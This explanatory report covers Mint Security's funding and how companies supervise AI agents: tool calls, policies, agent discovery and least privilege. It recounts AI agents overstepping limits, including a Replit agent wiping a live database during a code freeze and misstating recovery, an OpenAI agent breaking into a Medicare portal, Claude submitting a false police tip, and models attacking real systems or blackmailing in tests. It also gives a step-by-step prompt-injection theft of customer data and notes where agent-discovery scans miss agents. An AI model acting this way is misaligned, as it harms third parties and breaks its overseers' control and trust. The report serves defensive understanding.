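# Mint Security's $35 million and the tools that keep companies' AI agents within bounds

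## The company, the money and what was announced

Mint Security is a cybersecurity company in Tel Aviv that makes software for supervising AI agents. An agent is a program built on a language model that not only answers questions but also does work on a company's systems, such as editing code, searching databases and sending messages. On 1 December 2026, Mint's co-founder and chief executive, Or Sagy, announced that the company had raised $35 million. *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Accel, Dell Technologies Capital and Picture Capital among the investors.

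Most public information about Mint comes from its founders and investors, and reporters have largely repeated it. The Finnish firm Mint Security Oy and the product MintMCP have similar names but are unrelated.

### Agents, tool calls, MCP servers and policies

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions toward a goal with little or no human approval at each step. The model only produces text, and a second program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams, defines the harness as the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and a place to run.

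Suppose a developer at a retailer asks a coding agent to find out why some orders failed overnight and to tell the team. The harness passes the request to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model first outputs a structured request to open a file in the company's source code repository. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then requests a query of the orders database, which the harness runs in the same way. After perhaps a dozen rounds, the model outputs a summary of the fault, and the harness posts it to the team's chat channel. Each request to read a file, run a query or post a message is a tool call. Because the harness carries out each call after the model has produced it, other software can inspect the call and stop it before it runs.

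The retailer could write its own connections to the database and the chat system, or it could install MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The database's server lists the available operations and describes each one, and any agent that supports the protocol can use them without custom code. If the account behind that server can delete orders as well as read them, the agent can delete orders too, even though the developer only asked for a diagnosis. OpenAI likewise says that a valid credential or a tool connection may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it could do there.

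Ordinary business software also holds more access than it needs, but it usually follows steps its developers set. OpenAI's guide compares how conventional software and an agent process invoices. The software applies fixed rules and stops when something falls outside them. The agent might notice that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, infer that renewing it would prevent delays to the invoices, and try to pay for it. Even if the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, the renewal is a new contract, which nobody assigned the agent to sign.

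A policy is an organisation's rule for which agent actions to allow, which to block and which to send to a person for approval. The retailer might let its coding agent read anything in the repository. It might also block any command that deletes a database table, and hold any chat message that contains customers' addresses for approval. The last rule leaves a gap, because the agent has already read the addresses by the time a person rejects the message. OpenAI points out that approval of an outgoing message doesn't undo the read or close other routes by which the data could leave.

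Policies also have to work when the agent has picked up bad instructions. An agent reads its user's commands along with other material, and Google's *Focus on Agents* describes reliably telling the two apart as a primary security challenge. In OpenAI's coding example, a repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. OpenAI considers written instructions to the agent a weak defence against this and recommends repository rules that block the unsafe change, and credentials that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. The agent may still waste time or suggest something harmful, but the change does not reach the live product.

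### The financing

*Mint Security Launches With $35 Million to Stop AI Agents* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, reports that the $35 million combines a seed round and a $27 million Series A, with Accel and Dell Technologies Capital leading. That leaves about $8 million for the seed round.

In a seed round, investors buy shares in a company that is usually still building its first product. A larger round, the Series A, normally follows when the company has some evidence that customers will pay and wants money to grow. The lead investors negotiate the share price and usually invest the most. Accel is a venture capital firm, and Dell Technologies Capital is the investment arm of the computer maker Dell. Another Tel Aviv startup with a similar product raised a $7 million seed round, according to Ynetnews' *Capsule Security targets fast-growing AI agent security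 gap*, so the seed figure calculated for Mint by subtraction is plausible.

The $35 million combines a seed round and a Series A. Companies tend to raise seed money well before a Series A and start spending it straight away, so Mint probably had less than $35 million left when it announced the total. How much less is hard to estimate, because neither Stanciuc nor Faisal dates the seed round. Faisal reports that Mint plans to expand its AI research lab and scale up its platform, but did not say how it will divide the money between hiring, research and product development.

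Faisal also reports that the founders of Wiz, Armis and Cyera, three well-known Israeli cybersecurity firms, invested their own money as angel investors. Mint Security's team page refers only to "founders of leading cybersecurity companies" among the backers, which is consistent with Faisal's account but doesn't confirm the names. The division into rounds also comes from Faisal's article. The total and the three investment firms are better supported, since they appear in both Stanciuc's report and Mint's press release, *Mint Security Raises $35M to Make Securing AI Agents as Easy as Using Them* (2026).

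Stanciuc and Faisal both describe the company as emerging from "stealth". A startup in stealth keeps its product, funding or existence out of public view, often to avoid alerting competitors before it has something to sell. A startup can still have customers while in stealth, and Mint claimed it already had paying ones on the day it emerged.

CyberSecTools, a product directory, describes Mint's product mainly in terms of a "Permitted Operational Envelope", a preconfigured boundary on what AI components may do. Mint Security's home page does not use the term. The company promises there that Mint "learns from past behavior" to catch agents as they stray. The two descriptions are compatible, since the home page also offers fixed rules that a security team can switch on.

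### The founders and their advisers

Sagy runs the company and his co-founder, Tomer Shanny, is chief technology officer. They started it in 2025 and employ around 30 people, according to Faisal. Sagy previously led cybersecurity development in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, and Shanny spent a decade securing systems for the Israeli Prime Minister's Office. Stanciuc attributes both biographies to Accel, which as an investor has reason to flatter the founders but presumably checked their records before investing. Faisal adds that both men graduated from Talpiot, a selective military programme that trains recruits in science and technology. On its own page, Mint mentions only "elite technology units of the IDF" (the Israel Defense Forces).

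The page lists two advisers by name. Avivah Litan created AI TRiSM, a framework companies use to manage trust, risk and security in their AI systems, while an analyst at the research firm Gartner. Jason Clinton led infrastructure security for Google's Chrome and then built the security programme at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as its chief information security officer. Clinton's background is relevant because two of the agents Mint supervises, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, are Anthropic products, but neither adviser's involvement shows how well Mint's software works.

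### What the product does

Mint groups its functions under four headings: discover, observe, control and adapt. Discover lists the agents in use across a company's devices, cloud systems and online software, along with their MCP servers and "skills" (packaged instructions an agent can load for a particular kind of job). The list shows each agent's owner, connections and access. Observe records each agent's actions and raises an alert when something looks abnormal. One sample alert on Mint's home page concerns an agent with excessive access attempting destructive actions on a live database. Control lets a security team set policies by typing to Mint in a chat window or by flipping switches for categories such as destructive operations, sensitive data and prompt injection (text planted in material an agent reads, written so that the agent takes it as an instruction). Adapt provides a daily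 list of problems to fix. The software covers Claude Code, Cowork, Copilot, the code editor Cursor and agents that customers have built themselves. Mint says its own AI models, which it markets as "System 1 AI", enable it to tell routine activity from threats.

In the retailer's case, Mint would show the security team that a coding agent can reach the orders database and that the account it uses can delete records. Mint would also log the agent's queries. If the team had switched on the rule for destructive operations, that rule should stop a deletion before the database carries it out.

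All of this is the company's description of its own product. The home page also advertises integration "in minutes" and visibility "in hours", but doesn't name a customer who achieved either.

### Customers, revenue and the missing figures

Mint's two main commercial claims, "ARR in the millions" and "growing Fortune 500 adoption", appear in the summary at the top of the press release. ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is the yearly value of the subscriptions a company has in force. A customer who signs up for $100,000 a year immediately adds $100,000 to ARR, though most of the money has yet to arrive and the customer may not renew. Accounting standards do not define ARR, so companies have some freedom in what they count. "In the millions" is also a wide range. For a company about a year old, $2 million would be promising and $9 million would be exceptional.

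There is also no figure for how many companies in the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's annual list of the largest American companies by revenue, have adopted the product. "Adoption" could mean a contract covering every agent at a big bank, or one team trying the product on a few laptops.

The two news reports differ on who Mint's customers are. Stanciuc writes that Mint claims technology companies, healthcare groups, banks and retailers as customers but did not name any. Faisal, writing a day later, names the antivirus company McAfee as a customer. The reports may draw on different material, since Stanciuc cites Sagy's blog post and Mint also put out a press release. Neither report quotes anyone at McAfee, so the name is best treated as unconfirmed.

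Outside support is uneven across the rest of the announcement. Accel's account of the founders backs up its own part in the deal. For the revenue and the size of the customer base there is only Mint's word. That is common for a private company, which has no duty to publish accounts the way a listed one does, but some startups at a similar stage release more. Shulman (2026), in *Our next milestone will be a billion-dollar valuation*, reported that MIND, which sells software to prevent data leaks, had reached an annual revenue run rate of $10 million 18 months after its first sales, and a valuation of $300 million in a $72 million Series B. (A run rate takes recent revenue and projects it over a full year.)

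Mint did not disclose its valuation, Faisal reports. A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, calculated from what they paid and the share they received. If the $27 million Series A bought a fifth of Mint, the company was worth $135 million after the investment. If it bought a tenth, the company was worth $270 million. Both shares are hypothetical, but they show how little can be inferred about the valuation from the amount raised alone. The number of paying customers, the average contract size and the proportion of customers who renew are also undisclosed. There is no public price either, and CyberSecTools refers buyers to the company for a quote.

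## What it means for an agent to go off script

An AI agent goes off script when it does something that departs from what its user asked, what the organisation allows or what the agent's maker intends. The phrase comes from the headline of Stanciuc's report on Mint, and it covers problems with different causes. A deleted database, for example, can result from an agent's mistake, a malicious email or a disgruntled employee, and a company would respond differently to each.

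A request has limits that the person making it may not state. The retailer's developer who asked why some orders failed never told the coding agent to leave the orders table alone, but deleting it would still depart from the request, because nobody who asks for a diagnosis expects that. Organisations usually write their policies down, though they rarely anticipate everything an agent might try. The maker's rules are the limits that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains into its models. For example, a model should not break into strangers' computers, no matter who asks.

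The definition does not depend on harm. If the developer names the wrong table and the agent deletes it as told, the retailer loses data even though the agent followed its instructions. In OpenAI's invoice example, the agent that renews a useful subscription goes off script but may save the company some trouble. Off-script actions can also be routine. Mint advertises software that learns from an agent's past behaviour. Compared with that history, a new but legitimate task can look strange, while an agent that has copied customer data to the wrong folder every night for a month looks normal.

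### When the standards conflict

An agent can sometimes meet one standard only by breaking another. Suppose the retailer instructs its customer service agent to deny the recall of a faulty kettle, and a customer asks about the kettle. An honest answer breaks the retailer's instruction, but a denial breaks the model maker's rules if they forbid deceiving people in ways that could injure them. A security team that flags either answer as "off script" therefore also needs to know which standard the answer broke. Makers generally train their models to put the maker's limits first, then the instructions of the company using the model, then those of the individual user. Under that ranking, the agent should not deny the recall.

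Vague instructions are harder to rank. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a test of how an agent might behave if it believed its employer was concealing a serious safety risk. The researchers named Claude Opus 4.5 Atlas and made it an internal assistant in a fictional safety team at Anthropic, with access to staff messages, calendars and research files. They told it to be helpful and honest, and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming model. It raised this with members of the team and then emailed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

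Nobody on the team had asked for that email, but the instruction to do the right thing can reasonably be read as authorising it. An employer who doesn't want an agent to go over its colleagues' heads would have to say so, because an agent told only to do the right thing has to decide for itself what that is.

### Access and authorisation

A permission is access that a system grants an agent, whether or not the agent is meant to use it. Many off-script actions require only permissions the agent needs for its job. A support agent, for example, needs permission to issue refunds. If a manager asks it to refund one customer and it refunds 400, the payment system accepts every refund because it checks only whether the agent's account may issue them. Removing the permission would prevent the error, but it would also stop the agent from issuing the refunds it should.

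Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a more serious example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off, and the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as it usually did in its cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model used that access to take what Anthropic calls unsanctioned actions, meaning actions beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, and these affected real people and organisations.

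An agent with no permission to use a system may still get in if the system has a security flaw, as one did in Australia in June 2026. An agent that tries to open a file for its user, is refused and reports the refusal has stayed on script, even though its permissions did not cover the file. Limiting an agent's permissions can therefore reduce the damage it can do, but it can't separate proper from improper uses of the access that remains.

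### Five causes

Suppose a table of customer records disappears from the retailer's live database, and the log shows that the coding agent deleted it. The table below gives five explanations and the remedy for each.

| Cause | How the records come to disappear | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent takes the live database for a test copy. | Clearer labelling, backups and a quick way to undo changes |
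| Overreach | The agent can't get a software test to pass, so it deletes the records that make the test fail, although the developer told it not to touch the data. | Training the model to stop and report, and blocking the forbidden action |
| Prompt injection | An outsider's bug report contains text telling the agent to delete the table. | Restricting what the agent can do with material from outside |
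| Misuse by the user | A developer who is about to be dismissed orders the deletion. | Controls on staff, such as a second person's approval |
| Unintended goal | The agent deletes the records to stop the company from replacing the model it runs on. | Retraining or withdrawal by the maker, with containment in the meantime |

"Honest" here means only that the agent was working towards the user's aim and within the rules it had information about. Better information would have prevented the error. In overreach, the agent also works towards the user's aim, but uses means that the user or the organisation has ruled out. Anthropic calls much of this "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's definition of the term as behaviour in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given.

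One way to tell a mistake from overreach is to correct the agent's information and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. When the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it acknowledged that the harm was more likely to be real. The false information therefore explains only part of the behaviour. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

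Overreach can look much like the pursuit of an unintended goal, since in both cases the agent breaks rules without anyone telling it to. The difference is whose aim the action serves. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. The four cybersecurity incidents fit overreach better, because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been set, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide evidence of what they had done. The lack of concealment is the weakest of these signs, because an agent has little reason to hide an action that it treats as part of the exercise.

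Much of the evidence for unintended goals comes from constructed scenarios. Anthropic found in earlier research that leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and it has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. A business that only uses a model can do little about a goal produced by training, beyond restricting the agent, reporting the behaviour to the model's maker or switching to another model.

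Misuse by the agent's own user is the most familiar of the five, because companies had dishonest employees long before they had agents. The agent may be working as designed, but it lets the employee act faster and perhaps gives them wider access. It can also make the misuse harder to trace if the log records only the agent's account and not the person who gave the order.

### How prompt injection works

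To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker needs no account at the victim's company, only some way to plant instructions where an agent will read them. In the retailer's case, an attack could run as follows:

1. An outsider places an order and fills the delivery notes with text addressed to any AI agent that might read them. The text asks for a list of customers to be sent to an outside address.
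2. A developer who knows nothing of this asks the coding agent to find out why several orders failed, including that one.
3. The agent makes a tool call to read the failed orders. The harness fetches them and adds their contents to the model's input, delivery notes included.
4. The model now has the developer's request and the outsider's text in the same input. If it treats the outsider's text as an instruction, it produces a tool call to fetch the customer list and another to send it.
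5. The harness carries out both calls with whatever permissions the agent has. The agent then goes back to the failed orders and gives the developer a perfectly good diagnosis.

The attack fails if any step fails. The model may ignore the planted text, as well-trained models often do. The agent may have no access to the customer list or no way to send messages outside the company, or a runtime check may stop the outgoing message. An agent that only reads the planted text has not gone off script, since the developer asked it to look at the orders.

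Older software had a similar weakness. Attackers could type database commands into a web form, and a careless program would pass them to the database as if its own programmer had written them. Programmers largely solved the problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so the database never treats a customer's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation because they take in instructions and documents as one sequence of text. A harness can label each passage with its origin, and makers train models to give outside material less authority. But the model's response to those labels is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings. For this reason, OpenAI's guide, discussed above, relies more on limits outside the model than on written warnings to it.

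In an injection, unlike in misuse, the user is innocent. Investigators who see only the outgoing message might suspect the developer, whose session produced it. To clear the developer, they would need a record of what the agent read just before it acted.

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

As far as the published accounts show, the agents in the following three incidents went off script without prompt injection or any other help from an attacker.

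OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

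The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. In its review, the company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September, he said the government did not believe the agent had reached personal information "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

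OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

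Breaking into a government server isn't part of researching medical spending, so the agent clearly departed from the request. The most likely cause is overreach, since non-public health data could have helped the research and the agent went looking for another source after the first one denied it access. The test file it wrote to the server is a little further from the task because it doesn't help answer a question about spending, but it is hardly evidence of a separate goal.

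Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). His government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents.

### The false police tip, July 2026

The second case, which involved no break-in, occurred on 18 July 2026 during an automated test run by Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a form for tips to the police. The model filled in and submitted the form.

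*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude gave no name or contact details. It wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", but it had no such memory. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic noted that the site had not described a perpetrator.

The tip never reached an investigator. Philadelphia police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic alerted them on 7 October. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks after the model had sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and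 investigators working to secure answers", Fortune reported.

It is unclear whether the model broke its instructions. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, open an account, buy anything, enter personal data or make a destructive submission, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account quoted by Bot Mutiny. A false witness statement could count as destructive, since it can waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person, but the word more naturally suggests deleting or damaging something. The model much more clearly departed from Anthropic's intent. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a separate category for cases in which Claude submits a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

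Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in that report to persistence, but that explains the police tip poorly, because no restriction seems to have blocked the model. The model probably took a real form for practice material and filled it with plausible text. The false tip would then be an honest mistake, in the narrow sense used here. The instructions were also at fault, since a ban on submitting forms to real organisations would have covered this case.

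The same report describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, which fits persistence better. Fortune reports that in another case the model submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. Stan, citing the *New York Times*, adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

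### The Replit database, July 2025

The best-known deletion of a live database happened a year earlier. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not to change anything without his approval. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

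Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working on the app and described it in public posts. When he questioned the agent, it acknowledged the deletion and told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered the records, so the lasting harm was mostly lost time and confidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

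The agent had permission to change the database because it needed to do so to build the app. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, so no technical barrier prevented the deletion, even though it went against the user's request. Replit limited what the agent could change by adding a separate development database, so an agent that ignores or loses track of a freeze destroys only test data.

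The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence about the cause. When a user asks a language model why it did something, the model produces a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and people often blame panic for mistakes like this one. The false statement about restoring the data could have been an attempt to mislead, but it could as easily have been a wrong guess about how Replit's backups worked. Lemkin's posts show what the agent did and what he had told it, but not whether it had misread the state of the database or had disregarded the freeze to continue its task.

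### Finding incidents after the fact

Lemkin noticed his loss quickly because he was using the database. OpenAI and Anthropic had nobody in that position, and both found their incidents by searching old records. These searches are very large and can still miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three of its four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which also involved internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which an initial scan had found signs of internet access.

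The wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it came across the police tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because the company considers it and similar cases significantly less severe than the break-ins. But the Philadelphia police considered the tip serious enough to warrant a public rebuke. The number of incidents a search turns up therefore depends partly on what the searchers consider worth reporting.

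### An action that breaks policy but is what the user wanted

Suppose a developer at the retailer can't reproduce a fault in the checkout system with made-up data. The developer asks the coding agent to copy yesterday's 2,000 orders, including customers' names and addresses, to a laptop. Company policy forbids moving customer data off its servers. The agent makes the copy, and the developer fixes the fault that evening.

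The agent did what its user asked but broke the organisation's policy, so whether the copy was off script depends on which standard applies. The policy should prevail, because the data belongs to the retailer and its customers, not to the developer. The agent should have refused or sent the request to someone authorised to grant an exception. If developers make such requests every week, the retailer also has a problem with its policy. Supplying realistic test data with the names removed would stop most of the requests.

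An observer who sees only the tool call knows that the agent copied 2,000 customer records to a laptop, which any of the five causes could explain. If the observer also sees the developer's message, they can rule out most of those causes, because the agent did what a person told it to do. They still don't know why the developer wanted the copy. An employee about to join a competitor could send the same message, and the agent would make the same copy.

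Evidence about the developer's intent would have to come from elsewhere. An open fault report with a matching date would support the innocent explanation, and a resignation letter from the previous week would weaken it. Software that supervises agents may have access to the fault report but probably not to the letter. It can establish that someone broke the policy, but a manager has to ask why.

### Allowed steps that do harm together

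The retailer asks another agent to reduce its data storage bill. Under the retailer's policy, the agent may mark a database as inactive if nobody has used it for three weeks, pause backups of inactive databases and delete backups more than 30 days old. On a Monday the agent marks an accounting database as inactive, because the finance team opens it only at the end of each quarter, and on Tuesday it pauses the backups. Over the next month the agent deletes each existing backup as it passes the 30-day limit. In the sixth week the disk holding the database fails, and the retailer has no copy of its accounts.

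Each step complied with the policy, so a check that judged the steps one at a time would have approved them all. The definition of "off script" therefore has to cover sequences of actions as well as single ones. A request to reduce the storage bill does not authorize an agent to leave the company without a copy of its accounts, so the sequence departed from what the user asked. It still complied with the written policy, which had no rule about the combined result. A rule requiring at least one recent backup of every database would have prohibited this result.

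Intent is even harder to infer here than in the developer's case. A mistake is the most likely explanation, since every step saved money and the agent may never have considered the three rules together. But the same steps could have resulted from instructions by a saboteur who knew the policy, or from text planted in a document. The agent may also have had no overall plan. Agents often start each session with little or no record of earlier ones, so the session in which the agent deleted the last backup may have contained no information that the backups had stopped.

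An investigator could still narrow down the possibilities. If the agent had treated every rarely used database the same way, it was probably just applying the cost rules. If it had singled out the accounts, the investigator should check who gave it instructions and what it had read. The investigator could also repeat Anthropic's experiment on a test copy, telling the agent plainly that only one backup remains and seeing whether it deletes that one too.

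## Finding a company's agents and what they can reach

Discovery, the first of Mint's four functions, means finding and listing a company's agents. Many companies have no complete list because agents often come into use without going through the IT department.

Employees bring in some of a company's agents. *Blocking shadow agents won't work. Here's a more secure way forward* (Chuvakin and Kaganovich, 2025) describes a hypothetical sales director who connects a popular email agent to all his accounts to save time. The agent mistakes a client's confidential restructuring plans for a message from a new client and sends a welcome email that includes some of the details.

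Other agents appear when a supplier adds them to software the company already uses. According to Nudge Security's *Shadow AI agent discovery methods compared* (2026), companies that rely heavily on Microsoft 365, Salesforce or ServiceNow almost certainly have agent features running, whether or not IT set them up. Nudge sells discovery software, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

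Developers also build their own agents. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. They add that agents leave behind scripts, scheduled jobs and more MCP servers, some of which use a language model. In their mathematical model, unapproved software grows exponentially once these leftovers multiply faster than the company removes them. They did not measure either rate, so the model shows only that such growth is possible.

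### Where to look

No single source of evidence covers every agent. The table compares the main ones, drawing on Nudge's guide and on Canale and Soulis.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Installed agents, running programs and configuration files | Agents in the cloud or on personal devices |
| Cloud accounts | Agents that developers run on services such as Amazon Bedrock, often with their tools | Agents on laptops and in accounts nobody has connected to the search |
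| Business software | Agents inside products such as Salesforce, often with their creator and permissions | Products that don't make this information available, and most of what the agents do |
| Sign-in records | Keys and access grants that agents use, and who approved them | Agents that use an employee's own login, and local tools that need no login |
| Network traffic | Connections to AI services, including from unknown programs | The agent's owner and purpose, models that run on the laptop itself, and laptops outside the company network |

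The retailer's coding agent would probably run on the developer's laptop, and so might its MCP servers. A local MCP server is a small program that the agent starts on the same machine. Obsidian Security's *MCP Server Inventory* (2026) points out that it has no network port or hostname, so a network scan can't find it. Configuration files on the laptop usually list these servers, but some developers declare them in a single project's folder, where a scan that reads only the user's main settings will miss them.

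Agents are hard to recognise from their behaviour alone. They connect to remote services and run commands, but so do ordinary programs that download and install code packages. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that acts just like an agent but connects to a non-AI service. Their software, Agent Detector, therefore also checks whether the remote service is a known source of language models, and looks for configuration files and installed tools. They tested it on a Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Agent Detector found every agent in most runs and flagged no twins, while two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin.

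Its main weakness was timing. Some AI services share network addresses with unrelated services, and the detector tells them apart using the computer's temporary record of the domain names it has looked up, which lasts one to five minutes. An agent that worked on and off showed up in about one scan in three. Agent Detector scans once an hour. If each scan independently had a one-in-three chance of catching such an agent, all eight scans in a working day would miss it about 4% of the time. A script that runs once for two minutes has about a one in 30 chance of overlapping with a scan. The test was small and artificial, so it is better evidence of where detection fails than of how often.

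Combining sources helps, but the same agent can then appear as a program on a laptop, a key in the sign-in records and a stream of network traffic. Unless the software matches these traces, it will count one agent as three. An inventory also doesn't show which agents are missing from it. A buyer could test for gaps by setting up 20 agents of different kinds without telling the vendor and counting how many appear.

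### What an inventory should record

A useful entry for the retailer's coding agent would name the developer responsible for it, so that the security team knows whom to ask and what to switch off when that person leaves. It would name the model, so that the retailer can find every affected agent if the model's maker reports a fault. It would also list the agent's connections and skills, the credentials it uses and the data it can reach.

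The entry should identify each credential without including the credential itself. Developers often paste passwords and access keys into configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025, according to its *AI agents and MCP inventory*.

The hardest field to fill in is the data an agent can reach. A configuration file may show that the agent connects to the orders database, but only the database's settings show whether the agent's account can delete records or just read them. An inventory based only on configuration files would treat both cases alike.

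The sample entry on Mint Security's home page covers most of these fields. It describes a Claude Code agent with access to a live database and lists the agent's skills, connections and use of models. Customers can also ask Mint which agents can reach their most valuable systems.

AWS Marketplace's *Mint Security Platform*, Mint's listing in Amazon's online software store, advertises "agentless discovery" across laptops, business software and cloud services. Here "agent" has an older meaning, a monitoring program that the customer installs on every machine. Without one, Mint must learn about laptops some other way, perhaps from security software already installed on them. Okta, which sells sign-in software, does this through the security firm CrowdStrike to offer an inventory of AI agents on laptops. Mint's listing doesn't name its sources, so a buyer would have to ask which machines they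 cover. Unlike the CyberSecTools entry, it gives a public price of $100,000 for 12 months.

The antivirus company Bitdefender sells a narrower inventory. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), a largely promotional article, describes a product for Windows machines that recognises more than 50 agents and more than 70,000 skills. It records which systems each AI tool is set up to reach, but not the data that moves between them, and it doesn't inspect prompts or chat histories. That intrudes less on employees, but a security team can't tell whether an agent with access to the orders database has ever used it. Mint promises to show how agents are used as well, which requires collecting more information about their users.

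### When ordinary permissions combine

Suppose the retailer's customer service agent can look up customer records, read incoming email and send messages. Anyone answering customers' questions needs all three permissions, and none would stand out in an inventory. An outsider then emails the agent a prompt injection telling it to send the details of everyone who ordered last month to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, it looks up the records and sends them using only permissions the retailer granted.

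In June 2025, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). An attacker needs all three to steal private data through prompt injection, so removing any one should stop the attack.

In the retailer's case, the permission to send is the best one to remove. If the agent loses access to the customer records, it can no longer tell customers where their orders are, and the inbox still holds other customers' private messages. If it loses the inbox, it can no longer answer email, and an attacker can still plant text in an order's delivery notes. If it can't send, it can still read both and draft a reply, but stolen data can't leave until a person approves the message.

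Removing that permission takes employees' time. If the retailer receives 2,000 emails a day and an employee spends 20 seconds checking each draft, the checks take about 11 hours a day. Employees would also have to read each draft, because approving them all unread would in effect let the agent send email on its own again. The retailer must also block less obvious ways for data to get out. Willison notes that an agent can pass data to an attacker by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click. When researchers have reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors have usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took.

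A compromise would keep most of the agent's speed. Software outside the model could let the agent look up only the record that matches the sender's email address, and reply only to that address. An attacker who wrote from their own address would then get only their own data, and one who forged a customer's address would never see the reply. A person would have to help customers who write from a new address and contact couriers about lost parcels.

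Breaking up the combination protects only against data leaks. Even without access to private data, an agent that reads email and can issue refunds could follow a planted instruction to refund a stranger. The combination can also arise gradually. MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, as Willison points out, and each new tool can change the risk of those already there. A security team therefore needs to reassess the whole agent, not just the new connection, whenever someone adds one.

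### Least privilege and default-deny

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. One way to enforce it is default-deny, where a system blocks every action unless a rule expressly allows it. If the system instead allowed every action unless a rule blocked it, the retailer would have to foresee and forbid each dangerous one.

Agents need limits beyond a list of permitted tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies least privilege to whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call, and how much data comes back. The customer service agent might be able to use its refund tool only after a customer has complained, only for that customer's order, and only up to the price paid. The payment system could confirm the refund without returning the card number.

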